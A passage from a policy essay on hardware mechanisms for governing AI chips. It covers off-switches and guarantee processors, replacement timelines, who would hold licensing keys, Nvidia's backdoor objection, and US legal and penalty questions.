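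A thin barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to conduct heat extremely well. An enclosure around both would need openings for air or liquid, which an attacker could use. *Technical Options* suggests passing the air through metal foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that transfers its heat at the enclosure wall.

Repairs are the other difficulty, since an enclosure that technicians can open is also easier for an attacker to open. In a sealed rack of 72 chips, one or two would fail over five years at the low rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 0.45 per cent a year, and the owner could include a few spares to cover them. At the older estimate of 5 per cent a year, about 16 would fail. Smaller enclosures lose fewer chips to each fault but need a design that fits each model closely.

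| | Embedded off-switches | Guarantee processor and enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 0.5% of the chip's area for 10,000 blocks, plus design work | No firm estimate; the designers guess that owners would tolerate 1–2% extra, or 5% if the law required it |
| Readiness | Design only | Design, with early prototypes of some parts |
| Repair | Technicians can replace chips as usual | Difficult without breaking the seal |
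| Cooling | No change | Heat has to pass through or around the barrier |
| Inspection | Less important, because the chip stops by itself | Essential if the enclosure only shows tampering, and likely for all early versions |
| Can it fit existing chips? | No | Partly |

The off-switches look better if the aim is only to stop an unlicensed chip. They don't interfere with cooling or repairs, and they have no single component whose failure would unlock the chip. The guarantee processor is more useful for a treaty, because it can show what an owner has done without revealing commercial secrets. But it has to handle the chip's traffic without slowing it. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other chips would take about 3 per cent of its computing power. Ansari calls the full effect on performance an open engineering question.

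### What engineers have built so far

The first FlexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It also said the technology would remove the need for chip registers and inspections. By April 2025, however, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and that inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations.

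The prototypes are also behind schedule. In April 2026 Ansari still rated both designs as needing research and development. Engineers have worked on several of the parts:

- *Monitoring.* One FlexHEG prototype takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, according to *Technical Options*. A team in PL Network's directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere.
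- *Enclosures.* A company called TamperSec is developing them for AI hardware, and a recruitment post by jonathan h sought engineers to design prototypes.
- *Destruction.* *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk by the hardware developer Mehmet at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reports eight attempts to destroy a graphics chip physically. Four succeeded, one knocked the chip loose, and three did little or had an unclear effect. No tamper sensor was involved.
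- *Encryption.* Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among the 72 AI chips in a rack, according to VentureBeat.

Nvidia's encryption is the most important of these because it is in a commercial product. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that protected computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips at once. Nvidia designed the encryption to protect customers' data, and it does not restrict what the rack's owner can do.

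The explosive option looks impractical for an ordinary data centre. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip and might injure a technician, and owners would need permits to store and transport the explosives. A circuit that burned out the chip with excess voltage would be more practical.

Lack of money explains some of the delay. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank on science and technology policy, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build a mature prototype and test it in realistic conditions. That is the price of 750 leading AI chips at $40,000 each. The essay argues that industry won't develop the technology on its own in time, and so far that seems right.

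### How quickly protected chips would take over

Petrie estimates that engineers could write a basic licensing update in three to six months. New hardware would take years. *Technical Options* allows one to four years for manufacturers to add a guarantee processor to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced work. If manufacturers started in December 2026, older chips would reach that point between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

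The number of unprotected chips at that time depends on how fast the stock grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The calculation here uses Epoch AI's more recent and slower rate, a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year.

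Suppose that every chip sold from the start of 2029 has physical protection, and that all chips last five years. Then, at any later date:

unprotected chips = all chips sold by the end of 2028 − those already retired

protected share = protected chips ÷ (protected chips + unprotected chips)

By the end of 2028, manufacturers would have sold 320 million H100-equivalents, 16 times the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. By the end of 2030, those first 20 million would be out of service, leaving 300 million unprotected. Manufacturers would have added about 1,710 million protected ones by then, so 85 per cent of the roughly 2,010 million in use would be protected.

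Growth at that rate may not last, so the table also shows what happens if yearly sales stay at their 2028 level.

| End of year | Unprotected H100-equivalents in use | Protected share if sales keep growing | Protected share if sales stay at the 2028 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 317 million | 0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 312 million | 61% | 38% |
| 2030 | 300 million | 85% | 56% |
| 2031 | 270 million | 95% | 68% |
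| 2032 | 193 million | 98% | 80% |
| 2033 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because in 2030 the unprotected chips would still have 15 times the computing power of all the chips sold by the end of 2025, enough for more than 9,000 clusters of 32,000 H100s each. The unprotected chips would matter a great deal to a regulator trying to stop anyone from building AI with a particular dangerous ability, though little to one who watches only the most powerful developers.

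An early start matters more than fast replacement. If protection began a year sooner, owners would start with about 127 million unprotected H100-equivalents instead of 320 million. Emberson's faster growth rate would raise the protected share to 91 per cent after two years, but the unprotected stock at the start would exceed 700 million.

The figures are rough. Epoch AI counts chips that the largest designers have delivered, some of which are not yet running. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, so the number of physical chips would be much smaller. The five-year life is probably too short for an evader, who has no reason to retire a working chip on schedule. IFP reports that developers have kept using older generations for about four years to train their most advanced models. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters relied mainly on Nvidia's older Hopper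 generation, which includes the H100.

### Four ways to bring old chips in

Because nobody can add off-switches to a finished chip, a government that wants to cover existing hardware needs another method.

| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory firmware update | Three to six months to write | The owner can refuse the first update |
| Updates as a condition of repairs or new chips | From the next order | No hold over owners who need nothing more |
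| Retrofitted enclosures and monitors | One to three years | Easier to detach than built-in hardware |
| Moving chips to monitored sites | Under two years | Small owners are hard to find and expensive to move |

The difficulty with a compulsory update is getting it onto the chip the first time. Once the licensing firmware is running, each new licence can require a minimum firmware version. Until then, the chip keeps working on its old firmware, even if the law requires the update.

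Manufacturers could put more pressure on customers by refusing to deliver new chips until they had updated their old ones. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, a company that can't buy any more chips loses 60 per cent of its share in 12 months. Withdrawing the warranty would be a weaker threat, since at the low failure rate an owner of 1,000 chips needs only four or five replacements a year.

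Physical retrofits would make the update harder to remove. *Technical Options* estimates that adapting seals, locks and cameras to AI servers would take two to ten person-years, and that owners could start using them within one to three years. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but an attacker would have to defeat seals on thousands of servers without anyone noticing. The guarantee processor could replace the server's network card, which already handles traffic with other servers. Owners can swap this card, as Amazon does when it fits its own cards to Nvidia's racks. However, an external card can't monitor everything inside the chip, and a skilled owner might feed it false readings.

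A less intrusive option is to record the traffic without modifying the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sealed devices that would copy random samples of the data entering and leaving each server, so that inspectors could compare them with the owner's declared work. Doing this for individual chips would be very difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes similar records for a whole cluster, but does not try to find undeclared chips. Neither approach can stop a chip from running, so both depend on someone being able to punish the owner.

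Monitored sites rely least on new technology, because the whole building acts as the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors jointly watch the entrances that chips pass through, and install their own cameras to show whether anyone removes or modifies the chips. They rate monitoring the entrances as highly feasible in under two years. Most chips would not have to move, because the five biggest owners already keep much of their hardware in large data centres. Smaller owners would have to move their chips into a monitored site or sell them to someone who already had one.

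CNAS argued in 2024 that moderate hardware security could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Firmware updates and monitored sites therefore work well together, and a government could start with both before the new hardware is ready. They would still miss owners who avoid registering and chips in countries that won't admit inspectors.

### Chips from makers outside the scheme

An American requirement would not put a guarantee processor in a Huawei chip. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, about half of Chinese suppliers' shipments, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Chinese suppliers together had 41 per cent of China's market, and Nvidia had 55 per cent. In the first half of 2026 Huawei shipped 572,000 in China, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to a column in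 Townhall.

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end data-centre chips this year, more than double its count for 2025, and that Huawei will have over half the market. These figures don't account for the chips' speed, so they can't be compared directly with the H100-equivalents above.

Former congressman Todd Tiahrt argues in the Townhall column that more restrictions would speed this up. In 1998 he voted for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law, by which time the Defense and State Departments had concluded that it was harming American industry and national security. Tiahrt expects the Chip Security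 Act and two other bills to push chip buyers away in the same way.

Huawei can't supply many more buyers at present. It aimed to make about 750,000 of its main new chip in 2026, fewer than customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Its manufacturer, SMIC, gets substantially fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei brought forward its next chips in September but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. This shortage will ease, since SMIC plans a fivefold increase in its most advanced production over two years.

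China also has its own reasons to replace American chips. Its authorities openly advise companies to buy domestic ones, according to Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, so relaxing American rules might win back few Chinese customers. But the same article partly supports Tiahrt, because it attributes the stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to customs disputes and to Washington's demands to control how buyers use the chips.

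A chip restriction could drive away only customers in other countries. A price increase of 1 or 2 per cent is unlikely to persuade them to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, but the fear that a foreign government could shut down their data centre might. A location check carries less of that risk than an off-switch, so Tiahrt's argument is stronger against the hardware in this section than against the bill it was aimed at.

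Supporters of the guarantee processor think it could help sales. The IFP essay compares it to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had been driven. If a buyer could prove that its chips had stayed in place and done only permitted work, the US government might allow exports that it now refuses. This is plausible for a device that only reports. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open so that every government can check it for hidden controls.

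An open design might also be acceptable to China, and engineers could retrofit it to Chinese chips if the two governments agreed. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even then, any country able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing unprotected ones again.

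## Deciding who may refuse a licence, and under what law

An open design would let every country see how an off-switch worked, but whoever held the licensing key would still decide whose chips kept running. The key is a secret number used to sign each offline licence. Its holder could be the manufacturer, a government, several organisations that sign together, or the chips' owner.

Somebody who stole this key could license smuggled chips but could not switch off anyone else's chips, because an offline licence contains no command to stop. An attacker who wanted to stop honest owners would have to disable the licensing office or destroy its key, then wait for the owners' licences to run out.

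| Who holds the key | If a thief gets it | If renewals are late | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Free licences for all its chips | All its customers' chips stop | Delays for customers who are also competitors |
| One government | Free licences for every chip in the scheme | All licensed chips stop, at home and abroad | Refusals aimed at critics or foreign rivals |
| Several signers | Nothing, until the thief has enough keys | Depends on how many must sign | Refusals by a group, or by one signer with a veto |
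| Owner | The thief can run chips stolen from that owner | Only that owner's chips stop | The owner can always license itself |

### A company or a government

Nvidia could start issuing licences soonest, because it already signs its chips' firmware. Even if a government held the licensing key, Nvidia would keep some control over licensing, since it could sign new firmware that accepted a different key. Only a key built permanently into the circuits, as in Petrie's off-switches, would prevent that.

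If Nvidia issued the licences, Google and Amazon, which buy its chips but also design their own, would have to ask a competitor every 18 days for permission to run their data centres. Even without a refusal, a few slow renewals during a product launch would do enough damage, and would be hard to tell from a fault. A smaller chip company might go bankrupt, leaving customers with working chips and nobody to license them. A trustee could keep a copy of the licensing key, but thieves could then steal it from either the company or the trustee.

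Unlike a chipmaker, a government has no chips to sell, but it has more ways to misuse the power to refuse a licence. The US Commerce Department can already allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In June 2026 the US government went further and ordered the AI company Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models (The Next Web, 2026). Officials cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The order shows that officials can stop a leading company's main products while the company is still disputing the decision, though it does not show that they would punish a critic.

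Anthropic's models came back after 19 days. If the government had refused chip licences for that long, an owner with one spare 18-day licence per chip would have kept nearly all its chips running. But a spare would not have covered the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, which lasted 43 days, because two 18-day licences last at most 36. To keep chips running through a shutdown that long, renewals would have to be automatic, or the law would have to count the staff who issue them as essential.

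Broad discretion would make selective treatment easier. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, an amendment to a defence bill, would let the Commerce Department require different security mechanisms for different regions and companies (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Different requirements make sense if some buyers are riskier than others, but the criteria include "foreign policy objectives", which could justify almost any difference in treatment. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have cleared for the same bill, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act is mainly a check on a president who wants to sell more chips to China, and would do little for an owner whose licence was refused unfairly.

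Foreign owners would have even less protection. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman calls tracking and remote disabling by the United States "an enormous transfer of power to one actor". A bank in Jakarta that bought its chips legally would depend on US officials whom neither it nor its government could remove from office.

### Requiring several signatures

Requiring several offices to sign each licence, as Petrie suggests, protects against a single thief or hostile official. But the more signatures a chip needs, the more often a renewal will fail. Suppose there are three offices whose problems are independent of one another. Each has a 1 per cent chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year, and a 2 per cent chance of being unable to sign on a given renewal day. These figures are invented.

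| Signatures required | Chance a thief gets enough keys in a year | Chance a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 5.9% |

Requiring approval from two of three offices is better on both counts than relying on a single office. Over the 100 renewals in a chip's five-year life, the chance of at least one failed renewal is about 11 per cent under this rule, whereas a failure is almost certain if all three offices must approve.

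The number of signatures required also determines who can refuse a licence. Under a two-of-three rule, no signer acting alone can block an owner or license a smuggler. If all three must sign, each has a veto. For example, if the signers were the United States, China and a neutral body, China could shut down every licensed data centre in Virginia by withholding its signature.

The signers also have to be independent of each other. Three American agencies that all answer to the same president offer little protection against abuse by that president, and three offices that keep their keys in the same model of device could lose them all to one flaw. Governments that distrust each other make better signers in this respect, but they are slower to agree, including on how to replace a stolen key.

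Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect general-purpose AI to need international governance because it affects international security. Setting up a shared licensing body could take a long time. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that the first American plan for international control of nuclear material came in 1946. President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech seven years later. Negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three more years, and the statute took effect a year after that. If licensing AI chips took as long, chips sold at the start of the process would no longer be in use by the end.

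An owner could adopt a limit voluntarily much sooner. If the owner kept the only key, a thief could not use the chips, but the limit would not bind the owner. To prevent itself from quietly dropping the limit, the owner would have to give an auditor a second key and require both signatures. Bernabei and colleagues find large AI companies' voluntary safety commitments encouraging and suggest that firmware may meet less resistance than privacy critics expect. However, those companies promised to report what their models could do and where they were vulnerable, and giving an outsider the power to stop their data centres is a much larger concession.

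### The H20 and the backdoor objection

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a slower AI chip the company had designed to meet American limits on sales to China. The regulator demanded an explanation and documents about "backdoor safety risks", Fortune (2025) reported. A backdoor is a hidden way past a device's normal security.

According to TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and relied on three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data. Its statement did not describe any test of an H20. The regulator may have drawn on proposals like that of Petrie, who argued that Nvidia's H100 already had most of the parts needed for a licence, though a chip can have those parts without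 having a working off-switch.

Nvidia denied having any backdoors and in August set out its full argument in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It makes three main points:

- A built-in control is a single point of failure, and hackers or hostile governments would look for a way to use it.
- Customers would stop trusting American technology. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.
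- The United States has tried this before. The Clipper chip, introduced in 1993, encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

Nvidia accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker than it looks. The chip's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the strong encryption while defeating the government's access. This is good evidence that owners will get round a control they dislike, but it does little to show that criminals will take the control over. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) criticises the Clipper chip and contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, a part of the iPhone that checks firmware and helps to deter theft without letting officials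 read the owner's data. An offline licence can be public and predictable, and it likewise need not give officials access to the owner's work.

The strongest reply is that some systems only report. A location check can't stop a chip from computing and, as Transformer points out, needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence tool can't disable chips or change how they behave either, according to TechSpot. A mistake in a reporting system might expose a chip's location or let an owner fake it, whereas a mistake in a licensing system could shut down a data centre.

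Public debate often confuses tracking chips with controlling them. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, wrote in August that the Chip Security Act included a remote kill switch, although the bill does not require one. The confusion is partly understandable. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that month that American officials were looking at software or physical changes to the chips for better location tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A foreign customer might reasonably wonder whether a later law would turn tracking into control, as Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would.

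Nvidia's objection therefore largely fails against location checks, but it is a serious objection to licences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if the chips supported health care or critical infrastructure and had no proper backup. Nvidia's examples include MRI machines and air-traffic radar. A scheme limited to data-centre chips would not cover the processor inside a scanner, but it could still affect a hospital that sends its scans to a data centre for analysis. Issuing spare licences and slowing chips instead of stopping them completely would lower that risk.

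Owners already trust Nvidia more than the phrase "no kill switches" suggests. Nvidia could sign a firmware update that disabled a chip, and most customers would have no practical way to inspect it first. Today they can protect themselves by declining updates, but a licence that required current firmware would take that choice away.

### Lennart Heim's doubts

Some of the most useful criticism of on-chip mechanisms comes from within compute governance. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, argued for less enthusiasm about them in a 2024 essay, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. Besides the problems of tampering and slow replacement, these mechanisms control computing power, which is an imperfect proxy for dangerous abilities. Heim wants policymakers to decide what a mechanism is for, and check whether something simpler would do, before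 they commit to it.

Amazon would obey a court order to shut down a data centre, so an off-switch in its chips would add little except speed. The switch would add more in a country where American courts have no jurisdiction, but owners there have the most reason to remove it. It could work well against smugglers and their customers, who are beyond the reach of the law but can't afford a laboratory to disable it. That would last until somebody sold them a way to do so.

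CNAS would answer that the simpler tools have drawbacks too. It argues that without on-chip mechanisms, governments may fall back on blanket export bans that hit harmless buyers, or on intrusive surveillance of AI developers. But like Heim, CNAS warns against haste. It wants governments to start with country-level location checks and fund research on other mechanisms, because a rushed mechanism could force a bad choice between security and usability.

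### Searches, property and secrets

The main American law on chips, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports and later transfers abroad. It gives officials no general power over a chip that an American company buys and runs at home, and the Chip Security Act would not change that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes another bill that would extend export law to some remote use of computers in the United States, but only by foreign users. A domestic licence would need a new statute. The 2023 executive order on reporting clusters relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president collect information from industry, but that law is a poor basis for switching machines off.

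#### Inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business that refused them. They could get one without evidence against that business if a neutral inspection plan had selected it. Random sampling from a chip register should fit this rule well.

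The Court was stricter about demands for records in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It struck down a city rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker before complying. Some closely regulated trades get less protection, but the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. Congress should not assume that data centres would be the fifth. A judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner, so inspections could still be unannounced.

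It is less clear whether the government can make a company change the security of its own products. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help unlock an iPhone belonging to a suspected terrorist. Bernabei and colleagues note that the FBI paid somebody else to break into the phone before a court could settle the question. A statute that clearly told manufacturers to add a licence would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI's demand, which relied on a general law from 1789.

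#### Compensation and appeals

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. This rule is fairly simple to apply to seized chips, since in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court required payment even for raisins that the government made farmers hand over. A refused licence leaves the chips with the owner, so courts would probably apply the *Penn Central* (1978) test, which weighs the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action.

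A company that paid $40 million for 1,000 H100s before the law existed would have a respectable claim if an official later refused to let it run them. But the Supreme Court warned in *Lucas* (1992) that owners of goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. A company that bought the same chips after the law took effect would have a much weaker claim, because it knew about the licence. Chips already in use are therefore the hardest to cover legally as well as technically.

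An owner who is refused a licence would also want a quick appeal. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets a draft of the Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. The June 2026 text is less reassuring because it adopts the procedures of the export-control law, which exempts most decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. That may be tolerable for a delayed shipment, but a domestic licence should come with an appeal that the owner can finish before the chips stop. The office could give notice of a refusal one full licence period in advance, and a judge could order a temporary renewal if the appeal took longer.

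The European Union gives inspectors more freedom to enter business premises. The European Commission can order competition inspections itself, and the EU's highest court held in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) that these need no judge's approval beforehand if courts can review them afterwards. Some member states still require a warrant when a company resists. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property too, but expressly allows laws to regulate its use in the general interest.

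#### What the register may reveal

A full register would be valuable to spies, thieves and competitors, since it would list where billions of dollars of hardware was and perhaps who was renting it. American law can treat such information as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court found that the government might owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can also go to prison. The safest way to limit these risks is to collect less information.

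Bernabei and colleagues suggest that firmware should record only limited facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. That is sensible, but they would also let the firmware collect snapshots of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are often an AI company's most valuable secret, and a government store of them would be a far more attractive target than the register. O'Gara and colleagues list leaks of owners' intellectual property among the problems designers have yet to solve.

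### Whether owners may alter the firmware

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 can limit what owners may do with devices they have bought. Section 1201 forbids anyone to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as firmware. It also bans selling tools for doing so.

Courts disagree about whether the law against bypassing software locks applies when no copyright is infringed. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage-door openers sued a company that sold a compatible remote control, and lost because nobody had infringed its copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a different appeals court, whose territory includes Nvidia's headquarters, refused to require a link to infringement. An owner who removed a licence check just to keep using the chip might therefore win in one part of the country and lose in another.

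The Librarian of Congress approves exemptions every three years, and the present set lasts until October 2027. The repair exemption covers vehicles, medical devices and products designed mainly for consumers, so it does not cover AI servers. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a wider exemption for commercial equipment but supported it only for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream makers. Repair also means restoring a device to its original specification, so it would not normally include removing a limit the chip had when new.

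Researchers have more freedom to bypass protections. They may do so for good-faith security testing on a device they acquired lawfully, or with its owner's permission, if they take care to avoid harm. This would protect a university team that looked for flaws in an H100's licence check, but it gives much less protection to anyone who sold the result.

A chip law should not depend on the DMCA, whose purpose is to protect copyright. The manufacturer can sue under the DMCA, but it may not want to sue a large customer, and a licensing office might not qualify as an injured party. Prosecutors can act only if the offender broke the law wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. The chip law should itself ban removing the limit and say what repairers and researchers may do. It could, for example, require researchers to report a flaw to the manufacturer and the regulator some months before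 publishing it.

### Penalties that would matter

The DMCA allows damages of up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention where the injured party doesn't prove a larger loss. If altering each chip counted as one act, an owner who unlocked 10,000 chips could owe $25 million. At a rental price of $2 an hour, those chips would earn $175 million a year, so two months' income would cover the damages. Fines of a few thousand dollars per chip, like those for altered trucks, would be just as weak a deterrent.

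Export law carries much heavier penalties. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be $800 million for 10,000 chips at $40,000 each. The Chip Security Act would apply these penalties to breaches of its own rules.

Even $800 million may not be enough if few offenders are caught. To remove the profit, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection:

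minimum penalty = yearly gain ÷ yearly chance of being caught

If breaking the rules would gain an owner $175 million, a penalty of $350 million would be enough to deter it at a 50 per cent chance of detection, but at a 10 per cent chance the penalty would have to be $1.75 billion. Better inspections would therefore strengthen deterrence more reliably than raising the maximum fine again. A shell company with no assets would not pay the fine, so for such owners the law would need to provide for confiscating the chips and imprisoning the people who ran the scheme.

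Penalties imposed by private companies are less certain. Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States to run its location tool, but it has not said what happens to those that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Ordinary mistakes, such as registering a replacement chip a week late, should lead only to a warning or a small fine, because companies that face harsher penalties will learn to hide their errors. Deliberate tampering and the sale of tools for it should be a separate criminal offence.

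The licensing office should face consequences too. If it wrongly stopped 10,000 chips for three days, the owner would lose about $1.4 million in rent at $2 per chip per hour. Congress could let owners claim that loss from the government, which they normally cannot do, and make it a crime for an official to refuse a licence to punish a critic or help a competitor.
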